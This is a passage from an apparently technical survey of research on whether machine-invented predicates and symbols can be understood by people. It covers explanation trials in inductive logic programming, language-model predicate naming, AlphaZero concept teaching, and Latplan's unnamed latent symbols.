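Here C_ex is the mean accuracy of people who study an explanation based on the program, and C is the mean accuracy of people who study only examples. The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is positive and harmful if it is negative.

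The researchers used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory carries symbols for one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers disguised the game because three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. They think this was partly because many adults already played well.

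A system called MIPlain learned the strategy. Its rule for winning in one move simply requires a move that wins the game. This is its rule for winning in two, where A is the board before the move and B the board after it:

```
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), win_2_1(B).
```

A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The invented predicate `win_2_1` is true when X has two pairs and O has none. In noughts and crosses this is a fork, in which the opponent can block only one of the two lines. The designers supplied a predicate that counts pairs, so the system did not have to invent the idea of a pair.

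To win in three moves, X must make a move that creates exactly one pair, the opponent's reply must leave X with no pairs, and X must then be able to win in two moves.

The players never saw these rules. The researchers expanded the definitions, removed repetitions and translated the result into text and pictures, with some manual adjustments. The trial therefore tested the strategy the program describes, not how readable the program is.

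Each player answered 15 questions, trained on nine examples and then answered 15 more. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was correct, but only half of the players received explanations. Of the 90 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 whose first scores were close to average, with 29 in each group. The results depended on the type of position:

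- For wins in one move, explanations made no significant difference.
- For wins in two moves, players with explanations did better than those without (p = 0.028).
- For wins in three moves, the scores of players who received explanations fell (p = 0.005). The paper concludes that the explanations left them worse off than unaided learning would have done.

The harm is better supported than the benefit. If we divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three, to account for the three types of position, the result for three moves is still significant but the result for two moves is not. A second sample, of students at the University of Bamberg, was too small to settle the matter, with two students in one group and seven in the other.

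Some players also described their strategies in writing, but none described the strategy for winning in three moves well. The researchers suggest that players learned only part of it, and part of a strategy can be worse than a player's own rough approach. The explanation itself was correct, so a learned rule can be true, explicit and in plain English and still mislead the people who study it.

### The cognitive window

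Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call the cognitive window, which has two limits, one on how difficult the program is to learn and one on how difficult it is to use.

For learning, they treat a person as someone who searches through possible programs. Suppose there are m metarules (the rule templates described earlier), each with up to j conditions, and p predicate symbols. Each clause requires a choice of metarule and a choice of predicate for the head and for each condition, which gives m × p^(1+j) possibilities. If a group of people can cope with at most n clauses, the largest space they can search has the size

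```
B = m^n × p^((1+j)n)
```

The researchers predict that an explanation will do harm if its program belongs to a larger space than this. With the values they use for the Island Game (m = 4, p = 2, j = 2), each extra clause makes the space 32 times larger. Two clauses give about a thousand possible programs, four about a million, and seven about 34 billion.

The other limit concerns the mental work of running the program. The researchers predict no benefit unless the learned program takes less work to run than a solution that uses the fewest primitives. To estimate the work, they add up the lengths of all the expressions that a computer would handle while running the program. Each variable counts as 1, and an atom counts as 1 plus the total for its arguments, so a noughts-and-crosses board with nine squares counts as 10. Counting pairs saves a player from looking ahead, so MIPlain's program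 takes less work for wins in two or three moves, but not for wins in one move.

These predictions match the results for all three types of position, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers estimated n from the strategies that players described in the same trial. The estimates were two clauses for the online sample and four for the students. The rules for winning in three moves take seven clauses after expansion, so they exceed both limits. A better test would estimate n for one group and predict the results of another.

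The general idea is plausible, though, and it affects how we should read hierarchies of invented predicates. An older project on chess endgames limited each predicate's definition to seven clauses, plus or minus two, on the theory that short-term memory holds about that many items. This keeps each definition small, but it doesn't limit how many definitions a reader must combine to follow a decision.

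### The order of teaching

If a program is too big to learn at once, it might help to teach the lower-level predicates first. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with merge sort, which puts a list in order by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. A version of Metagol learned rules for merging and sorting. With `merger` already available, its sorting program needed three clauses instead of five. The researchers' measure of the search fell from 5 × ln 6 (about 9.0) to 3 × ln 8 (about 6.2), even though the number of available predicates rose from six to eight. They predicted that people would benefit in the same way.

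The participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. Half learned merging before sorting, and the other half learned sorting first. Within each half, only some received explanations of merging. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average, which left 19 or 20 in each of the four groups.

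People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on scores on either task. The effect of order supports the idea of starting with the simplest predicates, but forgetting could also explain it. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who trained on sorting first had to work through the merging material before that test and may have forgotten some of what they learned. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out effects of position.

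They also compared the participants' choices with standard sorting algorithms, and they do see a benefit from explanations here. Among people who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quick sort, an efficient method, rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 in the test (p = 0.031). But the matching group without explanations moved towards merge sort, which is also efficient, from 2 of 20 to 9 (p = 0.016). They highlight the algorithm whose use grew most in each group, so some of these increases may be due to chance.

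### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier trials with explanations, experts turned the rules into text and pictures, which takes time for every new task. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this work in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. A learning system called Hopper produced five invented predicates for finding a faulty component in an electrical circuit, and language models then named the predicates and explained them in everyday English.

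The researchers wanted to teach people to choose the most informative test. If any one of eight components might be faulty, a test that splits them into two groups of four yields one bit of information, the most possible. A test that separates one component from the other seven yields only about 0.54 bits. The researchers scored participants on how close their choices came to the best test available. The questions covered circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists, so the trial could also show whether the skill carried over to new settings.

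Participants learned from examples alone, examples with the language models' explanations, or examples with short explanations by experts. The expert explanations helped people who started with higher scores. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over examples alone. Ai and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and suggest that an explanation has to be simple relative to the difficulty of the task.

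Other language models had rated the automatic explanations more highly than hand-written templates like those that had worked in earlier trials. They criticised the templates for lacking context and depth. They also gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit. The researchers regard this as a critical error and had to remove those explanations by hand. A high rating from a language model is therefore poor evidence that people will learn anything from an explanation.

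Stephen Muggleton and Ute Schmid co-authored all four of these trial papers, so the evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers. A replication by another group would be useful, especially with machine-invented predicates that the participants did not already know.

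## Giving names to invented predicates

Students in the family-tree trial who named a relation correctly also applied it more accurately, although the trial couldn't establish that the name was the reason. The lava-crossing researchers named their predicates by hand, which is manageable for five predicates but tedious for hundreds. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could choose the names instead. They knew of no earlier system that renamed predicates automatically.

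### Seven models propose names

The researchers took sets of logical rules and replaced some of the predicate names with placeholders such as `h0`. The procedure then had three steps:

1. Seven language models each read the rules and proposed one name for every placeholder. They did this three times, because their answers varied from run to run.
2. Each model chose the best of its own suggestions.
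3. Four of the seven models scored all the chosen names. A correct and precise name received 1, a correct but overly general name 0.5 and a wrong name 0.

Fourteen people also scored the names for most of the rules, using the same scale.

Most runs took place in January and February 2025. The road-network case and the human scoring followed in July and August. By then, GPT-5 had replaced the two OpenAI models. Three of the seven models (Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and FalconMamba) were small enough to run on modest hardware. Current models would probably do better, so the kinds of mistake matter more here than the totals.

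The table shows how many names Gentili and colleagues counted as correct, with the number of predicates in brackets.

| Case | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Command R+ | Falcon3 | Llama 3.2 | FalconMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthors (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Family (5) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grandparent (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cousins (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
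| Arithmetic (16) | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Least common multiple (2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road network (1) | 1 (GPT-5) | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The larger models had little trouble naming the family predicates. The small ones sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to logic. Falcon3 named only one of the five predicates, possibly because the prompt asked for "only ONE suggestion for each predicate". In one run, Llama rewrote most of the family rules, which would be a serious fault in a tool that is only supposed to rename predicates.

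In the arithmetic case, one predicate meant "is a divisor of", and only Command R+ got credit for naming it. Most of the other models that attempted it suggested some form of "divisible", which reverses the relation, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but 12 is divisible by 3. o3-mini suggested "divides", which normally means the same as "is a divisor of", so marking it wrong seems harsh.

The least common multiple case had a single rule:

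```
least_common_multiple(X,Y,Z) :-
    G(X,Y,V), greatest_common_divisor(X,Y,W), H(V,W,Z).
```

For 4 and 6, `G` multiplies the numbers to give 24, and `H` divides 24 by the numbers' greatest common divisor, 2, to give 12. Only the two OpenAI models identified these operations. Gemini called the predicates `find_least_common_multiple_intermediate` and `compute_lcm_from_gcd`, which describe what each predicate does in this rule but would not help someone who found `G` in another program.

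This puzzle is harder than naming an invented predicate because neither `G` nor `H` has a definition. The rule doesn't determine what they mean either, since it would still be true if `G` were "least common multiple" and `H` copied its first number. FalconMamba suggested `lowest_common_multiple` for `G`, but every model judge gave it 0.

### A predicate from a learner, and 24 from chemistry

The road-network case is the only one in which a learning system had invented the predicate. POPPER, the system that POPPI extends, learned when one place is reachable from another. Its program, with the variables renamed, was:

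```
inv1(X,Y) :- road(X,Y).
inv1(X,Y) :- one_way(X,Y).
reachable(X,Y) :- inv1(X,Y).
reachable(X,Y) :- inv1(X,Z), reachable(Z,Y).
```

`inv1` covers a single step along either kind of road. GPT-5 called it `direct_connection`, Gemini `directly_connected`, and both Command R+ and Llama `is_connected`. Three model judges gave each of these names an average score of 0.83. FalconMamba's "can reach" scored 0.33. The researchers object that the space makes it an invalid predicate name, but it also describes `reachable` better than it describes `inv1`.

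The chemistry rules come from a benchmark for predicting which compounds cause mutations. The researchers hid the names of 24 predicates and published the names that the two OpenAI models suggested. A few are easy to check, such as `benzene_ring` for `benzene`, but others are not. Anthracene and phenanthrene both consist of three fused benzene rings, which form a straight line in anthracene and a bend in phenanthrene. o3-mini called anthracene a "fused aromatic tricyclic system" with "no bridge" and phenanthrene the same system "with bridge". The anthracene rule requires that no bond connect the two places where the rings join, so "no bridge" describes the rule fairly well. But chemists use "bridged" for a different kind of ring system, so the name could mislead its most likely readers.

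Gentili and colleagues concluded that only an expert could judge these names, so they left the names out of the human scoring. They describe the method as unsuccessful on this dataset and point out that the models had little to work from because nearly all the names were hidden. This fits what happened to the grandparent rules once `mother` and `father` became `g1` and `g2`.

### Do people agree with the model judges?

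People and models both scored the names for 26 predicates. The name people scored highest was always one the researchers counted as correct, and the name models scored highest was correct for 23. The paper concludes that the two groups mostly agreed. However, most of the 26 were easy. For four of them (divisor, product, quotient and the least common multiple in the arithmetic case), no more than two of the seven models had found a correct name. The model judges scored a correct name highest for only one of those four. They gave Gemini's `find_least_common_multiple_intermediate` 0.63 and `multiply` 0.50, while people gave them 0.32 and 0.75.

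The four judges had also proposed names, so they were scoring some of their own suggestions. In the cousins case, where the answer was "siblings", Command R+ scored that name 0 and its own suggestion, "different parents", 1. Gemini scored "siblings" 1 and its own suggestion, "sibling", 0. This looks more like inconsistency than bias towards their own suggestions, and repeating the scoring might reduce it.

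People were sometimes too generous. Four of the 14 gave full marks to "ancestor" for a predicate that meant "parent". Nor did high scores guarantee that a name fitted its rule, as the coauthors case shows:

```
P(A,B) :- author(A,C), author(B,C),
          researcher(A), researcher(B), paper(C).
```

The predicate does not require A and B to be different people, so a researcher who has only written alone counts as her own coauthor. All six proposed names imply two different people, yet the models gave `coauthorsWithCommonPaper` a score of 1.0 and people gave it 0.86.

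### Human concepts with their names removed

Every predicate in the study except `inv1` was a human concept whose name the researchers had hidden, so a good answer already existed and the task was to recognise it. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen similar rules in their training data, which is very likely for family trees. They designed the road network themselves to avoid this problem, but they designed it so that POPPER would invent a one-step connection, which is easy to describe in English.

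A learner that only minimizes program length may also invent mixtures, such as the earlier predicate that is true of anything red and of anything near a wall. The prompt told each model to give exactly one name per predicate, with no option to reply that no short name fits. Some models fell back on uninformative names, such as "complex calculation" and "custom operation". These are fairly harmless because a reader can see that they are uninformative. A plausible name that covers only half of the definition would do more harm, and a study in which every predicate has a good name can't measure how often models produce such names.

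### Predicting from the name alone

The model judges could see the rules whenever they scored names, and the people presumably could too, so they were judging whether a name suits a definition. But in a large program, people rely on names to avoid reading every definition. A stronger test would show people only the name and ask them to predict when the predicate holds.

For example, suppose the road network has only a road from Ash to Birch and a one-way street from Birch to Cedar. The table compares the correct answers with those a reader would probably give.

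| Does `inv1` hold? | Correct answer | "is connected" | "directly connected" | "one step leads from X to Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash to Birch | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ash to Cedar | no | yes | no | no |
| Cedar to Birch | no | yes | yes | no |

The model judges gave the first two names equal scores, but "is connected" leads to two mistakes here and "directly connected" to one. The longer phrase, which no model suggested, leads to none. The same test would show that "valid move" is a misleading name for the lava agent's predicate, since most people would predict that a step into lava is not valid.

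To turn this into a score, let A(n) be the mean accuracy of people who see only the name n, and A(∅) the accuracy of people who see a placeholder. The value of the name is then

```
gain(n) = A(n) − A(∅)
```

A third group could read the full rules, which would show how much the name leaves out. If the questions used random pairs of places in a large road network, a person who always answered "no" would score well, because most pairs have no direct link. So at least half the questions should be cases where the predicate holds or only just fails to hold. The test should also include predicates made by combining conditions at random. If the names for those score no better than a placeholder, but judges still rate them highly, we should trust the judges less.

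A name passes this test if people make the right predictions from it. The name can be a new word or a whole phrase, so the predicate doesn't have to match an existing concept.

### Names that help a program

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) names functions that it invents itself. It solves programming tasks, then looks for code fragments that its solutions share. It turns these fragments into functions, choosing the ones that minimize the combined length of the functions and the rewritten programs. POPPI invents predicates for a similar reason. The new functions have names like `fn_42`, so a step called AutoDoc uses a language model to write a name and a short description for each.

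One of the functions matched any of the letters a, e, i, o and u, and AutoDoc called it `vowel_regex`. It could then use the name to describe later functions, such as one that replaces consonants. This is a better test than hiding a known name, but the original task descriptions could have suggested the name. AutoDoc saw them alongside examples of the function in use, and one read "if there is vowel replace that with s".

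Grand and colleagues measured whether the names helped a language model solve new tasks. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved over three runs, without the extra search that the full system uses.

| Type of task | No library | Functions without names | Functions with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 76.1 | 53.2 | 62.9 |
| Questions about scenes | 88.7 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| Drawing | 32.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

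The model did worse with a library of unnamed functions than with no library. Adding names and descriptions recovered some of the loss on text editing but none on drawing. The gain on scenes was much smaller than the variation between runs. But the full system, with search, had the highest average on all three types of task.

The researchers partly blame bad documentation for the drawing result. AutoDoc named two polygon-drawing functions for how their code works, by moving and rotating, rather than for what they draw. It also claimed that the sides double in length in one of them, when the length is constant. Because AutoDoc documents the functions in order, it sometimes repeats a statement about an earlier function that doesn't apply to the next. A hierarchy of invented predicates would have the same weakness, since each name depends on those below it.

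These results are about how well a language model can use the functions. They don't show what a person would predict from the name `vowel_regex`, although that is easy to guess in this case.

### Teaching chess concepts without naming them

If a concept has no name, people may still be able to learn it from examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Each of AlphaZero's concepts is a direction in its neural network's activation space, so a position has more or less of it, and there is no symbolic rule to read.

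To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero components as possible, such that

```
v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻
```

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activation on the chosen line and z⁻ its activation on a rejected one. (They reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.)

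This produced many candidate concepts. The researchers kept a concept only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts were no easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

Four grandmasters each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions with some of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

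| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

This works out at about 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. One grandmaster went from none out of four to two out of four on a concept that takes several sentences to describe in the paper. It involves placing one's own pieces better while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. The lesson failed to convey another concept, which favours space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a later puzzle.

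The paper describes no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, although the researchers did run that comparison with networks. This gap is important because networks trained on one concept also improved somewhat on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the grandmasters may have learned something general about its style as well as the particular concepts. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. However, the scoring may understate what the grandmasters learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else.

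In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude that teaching of this kind "is possible at the highest human level". The data support that conclusion, at least for some concepts and some of the best players in the world. The data don't show whether ordinary users could learn a robot's unnamed predicates from a dozen examples. That task should be easier in one respect, because a predicate is either true or false of each example.

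### Do language models improve the prospects?

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues, with some caveats, that language models have improved the prospects for inventing meaningful predicates. It also says that inventing concepts the designers did not specify remains an unresolved challenge. Gentili and colleagues saw a hint of the improved prospects when Command R+, asked only for names, added a helper predicate of its own.

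*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In the system it describes, a language model proposes a predicate with a name and a definition, and Prolog runs the definition on positive and negative examples. The model receives the results and can revise its proposal. Aleph, an older learner, then uses the finished predicates to write rules.

The researchers tested it on nine types of poker hand disguised as trains, with each card as a carriage, its suit as a shape and its rank as a load. When they asked a model what the data represented, it identified only a well-known puzzle about trains. On its own, Aleph learned none of the nine hands in this format. Averaged over seven models, it succeeded in 58% of trials with predicates from a language model and in 80% with the Prolog checks.

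The system's checks cover the predicates' definitions but not their names, and a name can mislead. For example, the paper translates one predicate back into poker terms as `has_consecutive_ranks`. It holds when the highest rank is exactly four above the lowest and no rank repeats, with the ace counting as 1. A card player who saw only the name would expect it to hold for 10, jack, queen, king and ace, but it doesn't, and Aleph had to add a separate rule for that hand. Someone looking at a train with loads of 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13 would correctly predict that the loads are not consecutive. The definition is the same in both versions, but the poker name leads readers to rely on knowledge of poker that the definition doesn't include.

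Yu and colleagues also found that success fell from 80% to 67% when they stopped showing the model its earlier predicates. They attribute the drop to the loss of meaningful names and readable definitions. But the comparison removed both at once, along with the predicates themselves, so it can't show that the names helped. They call the resulting rules "immediately comprehensible" but didn't test this with readers.

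The claim therefore seems right for concepts that people already have or can easily build from them. A language model can suggest a useful predicate that a search through templates would miss, and it can usually describe that predicate. The evidence doesn't extend to concepts without a familiar description, because poker hands, like kinship and arithmetic, are human inventions. A language model may steer a learner away from unfamiliar concepts, since it proposes what it can put into words. Researchers could test this by running ADVENT on randomly generated target rules and then asking people to make predictions from the names alone.

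## Latplan: a symbolic model whose symbols have no names

Latplan is a planning system that learns its symbols from pictures alone, without a vocabulary from its designers or a language model. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018, describes the first version. A much longer paper with the same title (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) describes a more capable version.

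Latplan produces a world model in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. The model's symbols are `z0`, `z1`, `z2` and so on. They take no arguments, so each describes the whole picture rather than a particular tile or block. The designers supply no primitives, so all the symbols are invented.

### From pictures to a plan

In the 8-puzzle, eight tiles slide around a 3×3 frame with one gap. Latplan's training data are pairs of pictures, one from before a legal move and one from after it. Nothing in the data identifies the move, and the program has no built-in notion of a tile. It works as follows:

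1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each picture into a row of bits. A decoder turns the bits back into a picture, and training makes the result resemble the original. The two networks together form an autoencoder.
2. Another network compares the two pictures in a pair and assigns the change one of up to 6,000 action labels. The program learns to predict the new bits from the old bits and the label.
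3. The program writes each action's preconditions and effects into a PDDL file.
4. A person supplies pictures of the starting position and the goal. The encoder converts them into bits, and an off-the-shelf planner searches for a sequence of actions.
5. The decoder turns every state along the way into a picture, so the person receives the plan as a picture strip.

The prediction in step 2 has a restricted form:

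```
new bit = step( m(old bit) + e(action) )
```

Here `m` turns a bit into a number, `e` is an amount that depends only on the action, and `step` returns true for positive numbers and false for the rest. Suppose `m` maps false to −1 and true to +1. An action that adds 3 always makes the bit true, one that adds −3 always makes it false, and one that adds 0 leaves it unchanged. Each action therefore has a fixed list of additions and deletions, like the rules of the lava-crossing agent. Latplan learns preconditions in the same way, by predicting the old bits from the new ones.

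### Planning results

The 2018 version used 36 bits and came in two forms. One wrote a PDDL file but needed every possible transition in advance. The other learned from examples but kept its rules inside neural networks, where ordinary planners couldn't use them. On sets of 100 problems starting seven random moves from the solution, the second form solved between 72 and 100, depending on the puzzle. At 14 moves it solved between 6 and 75, mainly because its networks were too slow for the three-minute limit.

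The later version learns from examples and also produces a PDDL file. Asai and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 300 bits. This table shows the results for the search method with the highest total, and each row covers 40 problems.

| Puzzle | Plans found | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 34 | 33 | not measured |
| Lights Out | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Lights Out, distorted picture | 40 | 40 | 40 |
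| 15-puzzle, photograph | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| 8-puzzle, handwritten digits | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| Sokoban (pushing crates) | 40 | 39 | 38 |

In total, Latplan produced valid plans for 256 of the 280 problems. This figure is somewhat inflated, because for each puzzle the researchers reported whichever of 30 settings did best on these same problems. Sokoban was also a weak test of generalisation, because Latplan trained on 20,000 transitions from a level with only 23,363 reachable states. The 8-puzzle was a better test, because Latplan trained on about 5,000 of its 967,680 transitions.

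A puzzle's size does not reliably predict how hard it is for Latplan. Latplan did badly on a version of the Towers of Hanoi with only 256 states. One possible reason is that the smallest disk rarely appears near the top of the picture, so the networks had few examples of it there.

### Why a bit need not mean anything familiar

Training requires the bits to distinguish the states and to change predictably when an action occurs. A bit can do both without matching a statement such as "tile 3 is in the corner". Number the cells of the 8-puzzle from 1 to 9 and consider this made-up code for the position of tile 3:

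| Bit | True when tile 3 is in cell |
|---|---|
| `z1` | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 |
| `z2` | 2, 3, 6 or 7 |
| `z3` | 4, 5, 6 or 7 |
| `z4` | 8 or 9 |

Sliding tile 3 from cell 2 to cell 5 requires `z2` to be true and the other three symbols to be false. The move makes `z1` and `z3` true and `z2` false. This code works as well for a planner as one with a separate symbol for each cell, and it needs fewer symbols. But `z2` is true when the tile is in cell 2, 3, 6 or 7, and few people would think of that set of cells as a concept.

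The pressure to keep actions simple can also favour unfamiliar symbols. Suppose three lights in a row each have a button that switches that light and the lights next to it. An action can set a bit to true or false but cannot flip it. With one bit per light, the middle button therefore needs a separate action for each of the eight patterns of lights. The outer buttons change only two lights, so they need four actions each, for a total of 16. In another encoding, the first bit is true when exactly one of lights 2 and 3 is on, the second when an odd number of lights are on, and the third when exactly one of lights 1 and 2 is on. Each button then changes only one bit and needs two actions, for a total of six.

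These bits look arbitrary in a picture, but each one means "this button still needs pressing". The number of true bits is the number of moves left until all the lights are off. A person could easily learn this concept from an explanation, but might not discover it by looking at the bits.

*What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?* (2026) similarly judges symbols useful if they simplify planning. It reports that its invented symbols reduced the computation needed to solve problems without making the solutions worse, and describes them as "an interpretable interface for behavior steering". The three lights suggest that symbols can simplify planning without being interpretable, at least until someone explains them.

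We don't know what most of Latplan's bits mean. Asai and colleagues state only that the bits need not correspond to human notions. According to the published averages for Lights Out, which has a 5×5 grid of lights, a random press changes 4.2 lights but only 0.86 bits, so the model can't simply have one bit per light. But every press changes the picture, so an average below one bit is odd, and the 0.86 figure may be wrong.

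For the 8-puzzle, 225 bits changed at least once across the test pictures, although 19 would be enough to give every arrangement its own code. The model has 1,665 actions, while a hand-written list of every combination of tile, starting cell and destination would have 192. The extra actions could be due to bits that mix the positions of several tiles, but some of these actions may just be duplicates.

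Latplan's learned models have structure that planners can exploit. Standard search heuristics, developed for hand-written models, reduced the number of states the planner had to examine. Asai and colleagues suggest that either the learned models resemble hand-written ones in some respects or the heuristics also work on models that don't.

### Unstable symbols

A planner assumes that each state has one description, but in early versions of Latplan, the encoder could give the same picture different bits on different occasions. Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, named this the symbol stability problem. It arose because the encoder chose bits partly at random, and because slight noise in a picture can flip a bit that is close to the boundary between true and false.

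Most unstable bits carry no information, and the decoder learns to ignore them. The pictures therefore look fine, but the planner may explore one position many times under different descriptions, or reach the goal position and fail to recognise it because the bits differ from those in the goal description.

The 2018 system dealt with this in the Towers of Hanoi by encoding each picture several times and keeping every version, which is practical only for small puzzles. Asai and Kajino found that the system's code differed from the published mathematics in a way that happened to reduce the randomness, and they consider this essential to its success. For their own fix, they added a penalty that pushed unused bits towards false.

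The later version first removes the randomness after training, by always choosing the more likely value of each bit. It also changes a term in the training objective. Let q be the probability that the encoder assigns to "true" for some bit, and let ε be the probability that the designers treat as the default. The penalty for that bit is

```
−H(q) + α·q − log(1 − ε),   where α = log((1 − ε)/ε)
```

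H(q) measures how random the bit is and is greatest at q = 0.5. The usual choice, ε = 0.5, makes α zero, so the penalty is smallest at q = 0.5. Unneeded bits then drift towards this boundary between true and false, where a little noise can flip them. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is smallest at q = 0.1, and unneeded bits settle on false.

The change made the bits less sensitive to noise, but the number of valid plans rose only modestly, from 248 to 256 with clean pictures and from 236 to 238 with noisy ones. The effect on plan length was sometimes larger. In Sokoban, the share of valid plans that were as short as possible rose from 78% to 97%.

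Latplan's symbols may not keep their meanings between training runs. Asai and Kajino define stability for a single trained network and distinguish it from the reproducibility of results. The training objective does not depend on the order of the bits, so we should expect `z17` to mean something different after retraining. Adding one block to Blocksworld requires training a new model from scratch, so anyone who had labeled the bits by hand would probably have to label them again.

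### Checking a plan through its pictures

The decoded pictures let a person check a plan without knowing what any of the bits mean. In the 8-puzzle, the person can compare each pair of consecutive pictures to confirm that one tile has moved into the gap, and to see whether a tile has disappeared or a digit appears twice.

All 270 plans in the table were correct according to Latplan's own models, but 14 failed when the researchers' validation programs checked the pictures. Eight of the failures were in the photographic 15-puzzle. The researchers wrote a separate program for each puzzle and did not test how well people do the same check.

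A person can recognise an impossible step in the pictures only if they already know the rules. Asai and colleagues mention spacecraft exploration as a setting where nobody is available to write a model. There may also be nobody there who can recognise an impossible step. The pictures also show what the model predicts, which may differ from what would happen.

The pictures also don't show bits that have no effect on the decoder's output. An action might change such a bit, and the planner might then add steps to change it back. A viewer would see a detour with no apparent reason. If the planner finds no plan, there are no pictures to inspect, so the viewer can't tell whether the goal is impossible or the model is faulty.

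Preconditions are even harder to interpret. An average action in the 8-puzzle model requires about 6 bits to be true and 54 to be false. The file lists these bits, so anyone can check whether the conditions hold in a given state, but they can't tell why the action needs them or whether one is a mistake. Asai and Fukunaga acknowledged in their first paper that writing the rules in PDDL might not make the system explainable, because the symbols' meanings are unclear to people.

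Researchers could investigate this by comparing each bit with the known positions of the tiles. The 8-puzzle has few enough arrangements for a computer to encode them all and search for the shortest description of when a bit is true. If most descriptions were short, people could label the bits, while long descriptions would show that the problem is more than a lack of names.

*Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) points out that an agent can neither interpret nor execute Latplan's actions as they stand. A robot would need another component to turn an action label into movements.

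### Fixing the names in advance

Some later systems avoid nameless symbols by starting with a list of predicates. In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), designers specify the predicates and the actions, including the types of object that they apply to. The learner receives a sequence of pictures, the action between each pair and a full symbolic description of the final state. It has to work out the preconditions and effects. A Latplan precondition and a typical one for picking up a block look like this:

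```
Latplan:           not z16, z36, ..., not z194
Named predicates:  clear(x), on_table(x), hand_empty
```

A person can question the second line, for example by asking why the hand has to be empty. Predicates with arguments also apply to any number of blocks, so adding a block needn't require a new set of symbols. But the names still depend on correct grounding, and the designers have to know in advance which concepts will matter.

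In other systems, people name only the actions. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) describes SIFT, an algorithm that invents predicates from action sequences without any information about states. A reader could probably guess the meaning of a predicate that becomes true after `pick_up(x)` and false after `put_down(x)`. But according to the same paper, such detailed action sequences are unnatural and often presuppose knowledge of the domain. A related algorithm, SYNTH, needs less information about the actions but requires all the predicates in advance.

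For the three lights, a designer would almost certainly supply the predicate `on(light)`. The resulting model would be easy to read and would need 16 actions. A learner restricted to that predicate could not introduce "this button still needs pressing", the more useful concept for solving the puzzle.

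## Robot planning predicates: names from language models and meanings from effects

Latplan had to discover its actions as well as its symbols, but robots usually start with skills that engineers supply, such as `Pick` and `Place`, which control the motors. Combining skills into a plan requires knowing when each one works and what it changes, and predicates can express both. Some researchers derive predicates from the way the skills behave, so a predicate has a meaning before it has a name. Others ask a language model, or a vision-language model that answers questions about images, to suggest a useful concept, in which case the name comes first. Both approaches have produced a predicate meaning that the robot's hand is empty, so we use it as an example for each.

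### Symbols from skills

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) derive symbols from the conditions and effects of skills. Every skill has a set of states from which it succeeds and a set of states it can end in. To check that `Place` can follow `Pick`, a planner only needs to know whether `Place` succeeds from every state `Pick` can end in, so it needs symbols only for those sets of states.

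A robot whose gripper can hold one object tries `Pick` in many states, records where it works and trains a classifier to recognise those states. The resulting symbol means "`Pick` would work now". This requires both an empty hand and an object within reach, and the symbol combines these conditions unless the learner finds a way to separate them. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *VisualPredicator* that this line of work uses restricted kinds of classifier, such as decision trees, which limits what the predicates can capture.

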